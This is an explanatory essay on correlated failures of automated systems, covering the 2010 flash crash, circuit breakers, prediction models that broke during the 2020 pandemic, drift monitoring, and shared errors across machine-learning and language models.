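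This raised trading volume, and the sell program sold more when volume rose. At a rate of 9%, it would sell 900 contracts a minute when volume was 10,000 a minute and 4,500 when volume was 50,000, even if the extra volume came from the same few contracts changing hands repeatedly.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had dropped another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056, and standing buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, measured a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it.

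A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many of the firms that normally supply buy and sell offers had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Such a pause is a fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot work normally. This fallback is sensible for a single firm because other firms keep trading, but on 6 May many systems paused at about the same time. Some firms then returned to manual trading but could follow only a few shares, and others left the market.

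Sell orders kept arriving, and some could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote. According to MarketWatch's text, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 price. Some went through at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. But more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were within 10% of their 2:40 price.

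The market recovered in about 20 minutes, but investigators took nearly five months to explain why it had fallen. Regulators published a 151-page preliminary report after nearly two weeks, but Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) called it "not very illuminating".

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and said that the market normally absorbed such trades easily. A whole day's volume is a poor comparison, because the market had to absorb the order in 20 minutes. But the regulators' own figures lend the company some support, because they show that the size of the order cannot explain the crash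 without the loss of buyers. The company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were rising.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested the common claim that high-frequency trading in general was to blame for the crash, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and compared their behaviour on 6 May with the three calm days before. These traders shed about 0.5% of their holdings each second on all four days, and the day of the crash does not stand out on a chart of their total holdings. The same trading habits had done no visible damage on the earlier days. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders when buyers were already scarce.

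This study does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the study. The CFTC later closed its data to academics, so the researchers could not measure how much high-frequency trading cost the slower market makers.

The main rival explanation came in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, to give others a false idea of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't settle whether the crash would have happened without him. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) studied the full record of orders, including those that never led to a trade, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had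 caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, which was a large and clumsily executed sale in a nervous market.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. One caused the five-second pause on 6 May. In the example of the ten funds, a first fall of 2.9 makes the first fund sell, which brings the total fall to 3.8, beyond the second fund's limit of 3. If trading stops there and outside buyers bring the price back up by 1 before the second fund can act, the fall is only 2.8 and the loop ends. Without the pause, the second fund sells before those buyers can respond.

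A trading pause has to cover every place where the shares trade. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the E-mini had started to rise. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in all three, but orders went to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers, and the prices fell further.

The main evidence that the five-second pause helped is that prices rebounded after it. In slides for a public meeting that May, the SEC (2010) also put the start of the rebound at the pause. But the E-mini had by then fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues still favored short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading, over taxes or limits on fast traders.

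The older US circuit breakers applied to the whole market, and the fall on 6 May was not large enough to trigger them. The regulators' summary describes a trial rule, introduced within weeks, that stopped trading in a share on all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It covered the S&P 500 companies from June and about a thousand large companies from September. A system called limit up–limit down replaced this rule from 2013, first as a pilot and then permanently from 2019. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The market-wide circuit breakers also now trigger at smaller falls in the S&P 500, of 7%, 13% and 20%.

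Circuit breakers can also cause the falls they are meant to stop. In the example of the ten funds, a first fall of 2.0 makes one fund sell, and the price settles at 2.9 below its start. If a rule halts trading at a fall of 3.5, the second fund may sell before its own limit of 3 because it fears being trapped by a halt. Its sale takes the fall to 3.8 and trading stops. Without the rule, the fall would have ended at 2.9. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a model in which prices become more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes them more likely to reach it.

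In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rule. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, so the episode does not show how much the magnet effect contributed. In the United States, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

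### AI traders

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *AI financial crises*, apply the same reasoning to AI. The important decision for a bank or fund under stress is whether to sell and withdraw or to stay. They argue that AI systems will decide much faster than people do, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. If the systems judge that staying is best, the same speed could calm a market before panic starts. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the Financial Stability Board (2024), an international body of central banks and regulators, raised much the same concerns as the Bank of England about markets that move together and dependence on a few suppliers.

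Experiments so far have produced mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding. Traders act one after another, and each receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds if it ignores its own hint and follows the others. The models relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than people had in the original experiments, which suggests fewer bubbles. They could be led to herd when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

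In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, by contrast, many of the language models' orders went wrong together. The models read the same false commentary and drew similar conclusions from it, so they did not have to copy anyone. A market could therefore be exposed to a simultaneous sale even without herding in the laboratory sense. The funds of August 2007 had also reached their positions separately.

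## Prediction models in the pandemic of 2020

Many of the prediction models that hospitals, power companies and banks were using in early 2020 began to fail within the same few weeks, although nobody had changed them. Trading programs can cause one another to fail by moving prices, but these models had no such connection. A new disease and the lockdowns against it changed which patients were in hospital and how people used electricity and money, while the models still relied on patterns from earlier years.

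### A sepsis alert in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and hospitals try to catch it early. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model for this (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, which Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. Singh worked on the validation study and headed the committee for such tools at Michigan's university hospital. His hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, and many others used 5 or 6.

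Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to late April 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
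|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43% between the week that began 21 days before the first case and the week that began 21 days after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert, but this explains only part of the change. Even if all 953 earlier daily alerts had come from the kind of patient who remained, the share of patients setting off alerts would have risen only to 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from new or sicker patients, or from a model that no longer scored patients correctly.

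Singh thinks both may have happened, but the study cannot separate the two because Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis. Most of a model's sepsis alerts can be false, as figures from another hospital model show. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers nearly 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 140 of every 1,000 stays, and about 20 of those 140 would involve sepsis.

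If alerts rise by 43%, to 200, the count alone does not show how many are correct. If the model works as before and sepsis has become more common, affecting about 15% of stays, 95 of the alerts are correct. If sepsis is no more common and the model has begun to flag more patients without sepsis, only 20 are correct.

Nurses had to deal with the sepsis alerts whether or not they were correct. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported receiving too many. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts might not have suited the situation, since many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. Although the hospitals used the same software, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at large hospitals, while the results at small ones varied more.

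### Electricity demand under lockdown

Errors are easier to measure in forecasts of electricity demand, because actual demand is known almost immediately. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that their employer EDF, the main French electricity supplier, used as its leading forecasting tool. The model adds the separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

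| Average error | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Standard model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Model that adjusts quickly from the start of lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mixture of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model kept overestimating demand. The quick-adjusting version used a Kalman filter, which corrects a model's weights a little after each new observation. Obst and colleagues set the filter to allow for a large change on the first day of lockdown, which almost halved the error in the first month.

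The mixture, which combined up to twelve forecasts and gave more weight to those that had recently helped, did better still. One forecast treated every day as a Saturday, because weekday demand under lockdown resembled demand on an ordinary Saturday. This forecast was poor on its own, but it was too low when the others were too high, which is the kind of diversity Littlewood and Miller described. Including it reduced the mixture's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

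Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also tried transferring the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the transferred model's error was 6.09%, about twice that of the unadapted standard model.

Other grid operators also overestimated demand. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared published day-ahead forecasts for April 2019 and April 2020. California's overestimate grew from 1.28% to 5.39%, even though its forecasters had had about a month to adjust. Germany's forecasts went from an average of 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so its average error became smaller. Both forecasts were too high in April 2020, so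 their errors would not cancel if the forecasts were added together.

The evidence from banks is less precise. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes an August 2020 survey of banks operating in the UK, in which about 35% reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. Banks could rate the effect only as small or large, so the survey does not measure how much money or how many customers it involved. Bholat and colleagues attribute the problem to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment, and to banks letting borrowers postpone mortgage payments. Small banks were also using outside suppliers more, so several could come to depend on the same model.

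### Why so many patterns broke at once

A learned model captures correlations in its training data. In France, demand on a Monday used to be much higher than on the Sunday before, so the model learned to predict Monday's demand by raising Sunday's figure. This rule worked without representing the cause, which was that people go to work on Mondays. When they stayed at home, this rule and the rules for other days of the week failed.

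When Obst and colleagues adjusted the evening version of the model to lockdown data, only the weights on demand one day and one week earlier changed noticeably. The weight on the previous day's demand fell most for Mondays and rose most for Saturdays, because Fridays had become quieter. All of these patterns depended on people going out to work, although they had looked separate and dependable for eight years.

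A shift can change a model's inputs, as when hospitals fill with sicker patients, or it can change the outcome that follows from the same inputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* calls the first data drift and the second concept drift. Chen and colleagues compared demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, both weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two pronounced peaks in 2019 but was nearly flat in 2020, apart from a small rise in the early evening. A model that used only weather and calendar data would have predicted nearly the same demand for both days.

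A model can become less accurate on one standard measure and more accurate on another. This happened after the pandemic began to an emergency-department model by Duckworth and colleagues that predicted hospital admissions. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* attributes this to a shift in the outcome the model was predicting. The same paper reports that planned operations at its own institution suddenly fell and surgical patients were more severely ill. Much of this change had reversed after the second wave, so a model fitted closely to the first wave could have become wrong again when ordinary patients returned.

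Slow change harms a model's predictions much less than sudden change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examines a sepsis model that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and then tested on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis than before and raised seven more false alarms. That decline took most of a decade, whereas the French model's error more than tripled within a month.

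### Models that look equal on ordinary tests

If the training data do not determine how a model should behave under new conditions, its behavior there may depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently under other conditions.

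One example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the number of people an infected person infects per day, and the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the first number minus the reciprocal of the second. If the numbers are 0.4 and 5, the growth rate is 0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2. If they are 0.25 and 20, the rate is the same, 0.25 − 1/20 = 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, and more early data of the same kind would not show which is right. But by the standard equations, 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and 48% in the second.

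The same thing happens in large neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On an ordinary test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated pictures.

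Ten models for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina showed similar variation when tested on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic would have to test such a model with its own camera before installing it.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this problem from structural failure, in which a model does well on the training data by learning the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every network trained well on those pictures would tend to use the ink, whatever its seed, and would lose that clue on unmarked skin.

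When a whole fleet runs copies of one model, every vehicle shares any fault that came from that model's random seed. Suppose one seed in ten produces a model that fails in fog. If an operator trains one model and copies it to 1,000 vehicles, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail on the first foggy morning. If each vehicle had a model trained from its own seed, about 100 would fail. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, just as it is the same for the independent and synchronised fleets with equal failure rates. Separate seeds would not help against the ink.

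### Models that get worse together

Separately trained networks also have much in common when the data shifts. Miller and colleagues had already found that, on many tests, a network's accuracy on ordinary data predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of networks and more than 20 sets of shifted data, and found that the same holds for agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer.

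The relation is a straight line after a rescaling that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

For small photographs with simulated fog, the accuracy line had slope a = 0.834 and intercept b = −0.228. A network that is right on 95% of clear pictures should therefore be right on about 87% of foggy ones, and one that is right on 90% should drop to about 80%. The agreement line was nearly the same, with a = 0.870 and b = −0.239, and gives estimates of 88% and 81%.

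Measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answers, so an operator with several networks and a batch of new, unlabelled pictures can find the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy. Where the line held, the average error of these estimates was at most two percentage points. The method depends on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed but did not fully explain, and the two lines matched only for neural networks.

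On some data there was no clear line. For the six shifts where the line fit best, it accounted for at least 97% of the variation in accuracy between networks. For Camelyon17, a set of cancer-tissue images, it accounted for only 26%, and networks with the same score on ordinary images differed widely on the shifted ones. Agreement between networks did not follow a line there either, so an operator who checked it would at least have a reason not to trust the estimate.

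Camelyon17 therefore looks like a case of underspecification, while the straight lines describe a loss that networks share. Both can occur in one test. The 50 networks with different seeds lost an average of 56 points on pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. The seed affected the size of the loss, but no seed came close to preventing it.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested their networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Their figures show how often two networks made the same mistake. Two networks can't both be right more often than the average network is, so any agreement beyond that rate must be on wrong answers.

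| On unusual photographs | 50 standard networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Pairs giving the same answer | 49.1% | 74.7% |
| Pairs giving the same wrong answer | at least 23.2% | at least 22.7% |

The larger networks had already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and they were right twice as often. But a pair of them gave the same wrong answer on more than a fifth of the photographs. All the larger networks started from one pretrained model, so they had more in common than a seed-only comparison would suggest.

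Work from 2026 found both patterns in language models. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the models performed equally well under neutral commentary. Misleading commentary made them all worse, but some much more than others. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, programs written by coding agents also differed widely after passing the same kind of acceptance test. Neither experiment tested the straight-line relation, which may not hold for market orders or computer programs.

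Medical research has been slower to study this. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) notes that little research has examined how the inputs to models that predict admission from emergency triage change over time, or how those changes affect accuracy.

### Monitoring for drift

The simplest monitors compare recent inputs with older ones. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the inputs into groups and adds up

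(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the groups. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients used to come for planned treatment and 40% as emergencies, and the shares are now 20% and 80%. The index is 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

Such a monitor gives a warning before anyone knows whether the predictions were right, but it cannot detect a change that does not affect the inputs. On the first day of the French lockdown, for example, the temperature and calendar inputs looked normal. Checking whether models agree has the same limitation. If the inputs stay the same, all the models give the same answers as before, so their agreement does not change even if they are all now wrong.

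A cumulative-sum test checks for a persistent change in a single number. It keeps a running total of how far the number is above its usual level plus a small allowance, and the total is reset to zero whenever it would become negative. In the 24 hospitals, about 9% of patients normally had an alert, so with an allowance of one point, the threshold was 10%. The weekly figures never rose above 10% before the first COVID-19 case, so the total stayed at zero. It rose to 1 in the second week after the first case, when 11% of patients had an alert, and to 6 in the third, when 15% did.

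An alarm set at 5 would have sounded at the end of that third week, shortly before Michigan's pause. However, a good limit is easy to choose after seeing the data, and one low enough for a single hospital's much noisier figures might cause frequent false alarms. The choice of which number to monitor also matters. In the second week, the total number of alerts was slightly lower than before the pandemic because the hospitals had fewer patients.

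The most direct monitor tracks errors, but errors can't be measured until outcomes are known. Suppose a model is normally wrong 2% of the time, and an alarm sounds when its seven-day average error reaches 10%. The daily error then jumps to 40% and stays there. After the first day, the average is (6 × 2% + 40%) / 7 = 7.4%. After the second, it is (5 × 2% + 2 × 40%) / 7 = 12.9%, and the alarm sounds.

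If outcomes arrive 30 days late, the owner sees the results for day 2 on day 32, and only then does the alarm sound. At 1,000 predictions a day, the model has by then made about 12,800 errors, compared with 800 if the alarm had sounded on day 2. Averaging over a single day would trigger the alarm only one day earlier. A disturbance that lasts three weeks would end before the owner learned of it.

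Electricity forecasters could compare each forecast with actual demand soon afterwards and correct the model. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower will default, and postponed payments can delay the answer further. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* calls for more continuous monitoring than static tests provide. A lender also has to watch earlier signs, such as changes in applicants' incomes, because checking a loan model more often does not reveal defaults sooner.

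### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some systems also check each input separately and raise an alarm if it looks unlike the training data. One way to do this is to train several networks with different seeds and compare their answers. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of networks were effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs and lowering confidence in predictions about them.

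The paper's figures allow a rough test of the idea. Two of the standard networks disagreed on 50.9% of the unusual photographs and on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. An alarm that sounded at every disagreement would catch about half of the unusual photographs, but if only one photograph in a hundred were unusual, about 98% of the alarms would be false. The larger networks disagreed on only 9.4% of ordinary photographs, so they would cause fewer false alarms, but they would catch only 25.3% of the unusual ones. A practical detector would use more than two networks and take account of how confident each one is, but it would still have trouble when they confidently make the same mistake.

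Identical copies of one network always give the same output for the same input, so each unit would need several different networks or some other kind of detector.

A detector that works well on each machine can also stop a whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each raise an alarm 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and then stop and wait for human help. About ten are waiting at any moment. On the first snowy morning, 900 raise an alarm within minutes, far more than the helpers can answer. Nearly the whole fleet stands still, although every detector has worked correctly. The trading firms' automatic pauses on 6 May 2010 had a similar effect.

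If false alarms were independent, 1,000 robots would almost never produce 100 at the same moment, so a central monitor could recognise a shared problem from such a burst within minutes, without waiting for outcomes. It could then switch the robots to a slower way of working, if someone had designed and tested one for snow. But an update that made every detector too sensitive would produce the same burst on a clear day, so the operator would still have to find out whether the robots' surroundings or their software had changed.

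## Shared errors across AI models, 2021 to 2026

A company that does not want to fail along with its competitors can buy its AI from a different supplier, or run models from several suppliers and compare their answers. Either plan works only if the models fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, found that separately written programs share many of their failures. Since 2021 researchers have looked for the same pattern in machine learning models and disagreed about how much harm it does.

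### Why a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

Hiring is the usual example, because many employers buy applicant-screening software from the same few vendors. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100 list of the largest US companies, relied on a single vendor, HireVue.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that the employers cannot see. Each employer can either rank the candidates itself, making its own mistakes, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

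In one version of the model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs of candidates that the ranking puts in the wrong order. The number φ is greater than 1, and a higher φ means more accurate rankings.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. Let φ be 1.5 for each employer's own ranking and 1.575 for the algorithm. Averaging over all possible rankings gives these values:

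| | First hire | Second hire | Average per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both employers rank for themselves | 6.32 | 5.20 | 5.76 |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.46 | 5.00 | 5.73 |

The algorithm improves the first hire slightly. But the employer that hires second has to take the second candidate on the same list, who in this example is worth 5.00 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random. When the employers rank separately, the second employer may choose a good candidate whom the first underrated.

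If only one employer adopts the algorithm, its average rises from 5.76 to 5.88 and its competitor's falls to 5.72. The competitor can then raise its own average to 5.73 by adopting the algorithm too. Both employers now have lower averages than before the algorithm existed, but either would do worse by dropping it alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. They proved that with rankings of this kind, for any candidate values and any level of employer accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the employers that both would adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

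The loss in the example is less than 0.5%, and the trap exists only if the algorithm's φ is between about 1.57 and 1.60. If φ is higher, both employers gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples include a loss of about 4% with two employers, and one with three employers in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also found that with some kinds of ranking error, sharing makes no difference or helps. Their result shows that a better shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock, but it does not show that this is common.

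Later theoretical work has mostly found that the danger to average quality is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that welfare losses stay modest when firms can rationally choose whether to adopt the common algorithm. It also considers a shared algorithm that averages the estimates the firms would otherwise have made separately. All the firms then have the same list, but it combines the information that used to be spread among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in its own hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve greatly if firms take one another into account when they use a shared score, instead of just following its recommendation.

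These papers give theoretical support to the view that some markets can tolerate, or even benefit from, a shared judgement. They cover the average quality of hires when the algorithm is working as usual, but not the effects on particular applicants or what happens when the algorithm is used in unfamiliar conditions.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that most research on hiring algorithms has taken the employers' perspective, although an applicant's prospects depend on the combined decisions of many employers. A shared model can reduce the total number of errors and still leave more people without a job. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently, then 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects only 5%, each makes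 a quarter as many mistakes, but the share of good applicants rejected by all three rises to 5%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what people need from the systems. It is worse for someone who needs one job offer. For a hospital that needs each scan read correctly, the more accurate model is better on most days, but the hospital still has to consider what it would do if the model failed for everyone at once.

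Bommasani and colleagues call the tendency of all systems to fail the same people outcome homogenization. They measure it as

(share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

The denominator is the share of people every system would be expected to fail if the systems erred independently. For three systems that each err 20% of the time, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 80 people in 10,000. If all three systems fail 400 of the 10,000, the ratio is 5. If they always fail the same people, all three fail 2,000 and the ratio is 25.

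The highest possible ratio depends on the error rate. For three systems that each err 1% of the time, it is 10,000. A very large ratio between accurate systems can therefore describe a small number of people, so readers also need to know the share of people affected.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether shared training data makes failures more alike. They trained simple models on US census records to predict people's employment status, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance coverage. The models for the three tasks were trained either on the same people or on a different group for each task, drawn from the same population. Error rates were almost identical, but models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, so shared data is only part of the explanation.

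Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared failures. For photographs of faces, models built on a common foundation model shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch on the face dataset alone, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the face dataset. For text, failures were most homogeneous when only a simple classifier was trained on top of an unchanged foundation model. How a supplier adapts a foundation model may therefore matter as much as which one it starts from.

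### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of shared errors in commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used an existing audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++, which had tested three products on each of 11 datasets. The products recognised emotions in faces, understood spoken commands or judged whether a piece of text was favourable. On every dataset, all three products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The rate expected under independence is calculated here by multiplying the three published error rates.

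| Dataset | Error rates of the three products | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Text opinions (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Text opinions (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The ratios range from about 3 for IMDB to about 22 for WAIMAI. On many of the datasets, when the most accurate product failed, both of the others also failed about half the time. Using different suppliers gave some protection, but far less than three independent systems would have given.

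The products improved over the three years, but few of the improvements were on items that all of them had got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's product corrected 78 WAIMAI items that all three had got wrong, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that both competitors also got wrong. Across all the datasets, 27% of a product's errors were on items that the other two also got wrong, but only about 10% of its improvements were on such items.

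Models could share errors simply because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed that varying difficulty is enough to make unconnected programs fail together. Suppose three systems each err on 20% of items overall, but on 70% of the hardest quarter and about 3% of the rest. Even if nothing else connects them, all three will fail on about 8.6% of items, compared with 0.8% if every item were equally hard.

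Toups and colleagues found that reproducing their results would require difficulties of about this size, which they consider extreme. For one of the face datasets, they also had labels from ten people for each image. The products failed together more often on faces that people disagreed about, but they also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone read the same way, so difficulty is only a partial explanation. Shared training data or components may explain some of the rest, but the suppliers had disclosed too little about their products for Toups and colleagues to test this.

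On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists failed on the same pictures even more often, relative to chance, than two AI models did. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not vary significantly with skin tone.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

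Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

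More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. If two models are each right on 95% of questions, they must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. Kim and colleagues' figure avoids this effect because it includes only questions that both models got wrong. However, the few questions that strong models still get wrong may be those with an especially plausible wrong answer, which would also increase agreement. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case two models that are both right will appear to share an error.

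In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how often each pair of models would choose the same wrong answer by chance, based on the wrong answers other models gave to the same question. A wrong answer that many models choose raises this baseline, so a pair's agreement on it no longer counts as evidence of a special link between the two. They also adjusted for the two models' accuracy and the difference between them in accuracy.

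They wanted to know whether a buyer could predict shared failures from ordinary text, without access to a model's training data or internal workings. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, about 190,000 responses in all, and measured how different the models' texts were by compressing them. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

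[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 500 bytes each. If they are identical, the joined text also compresses to about 500 bytes, and the distance is close to 0. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to 1,000 bytes, and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is 0.6.

Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes in each response and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the characters but loses their order, so the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not account for had to come from order. They call this remainder inferred generative-process diversity because they take it to reflect differences in how the models produce text.

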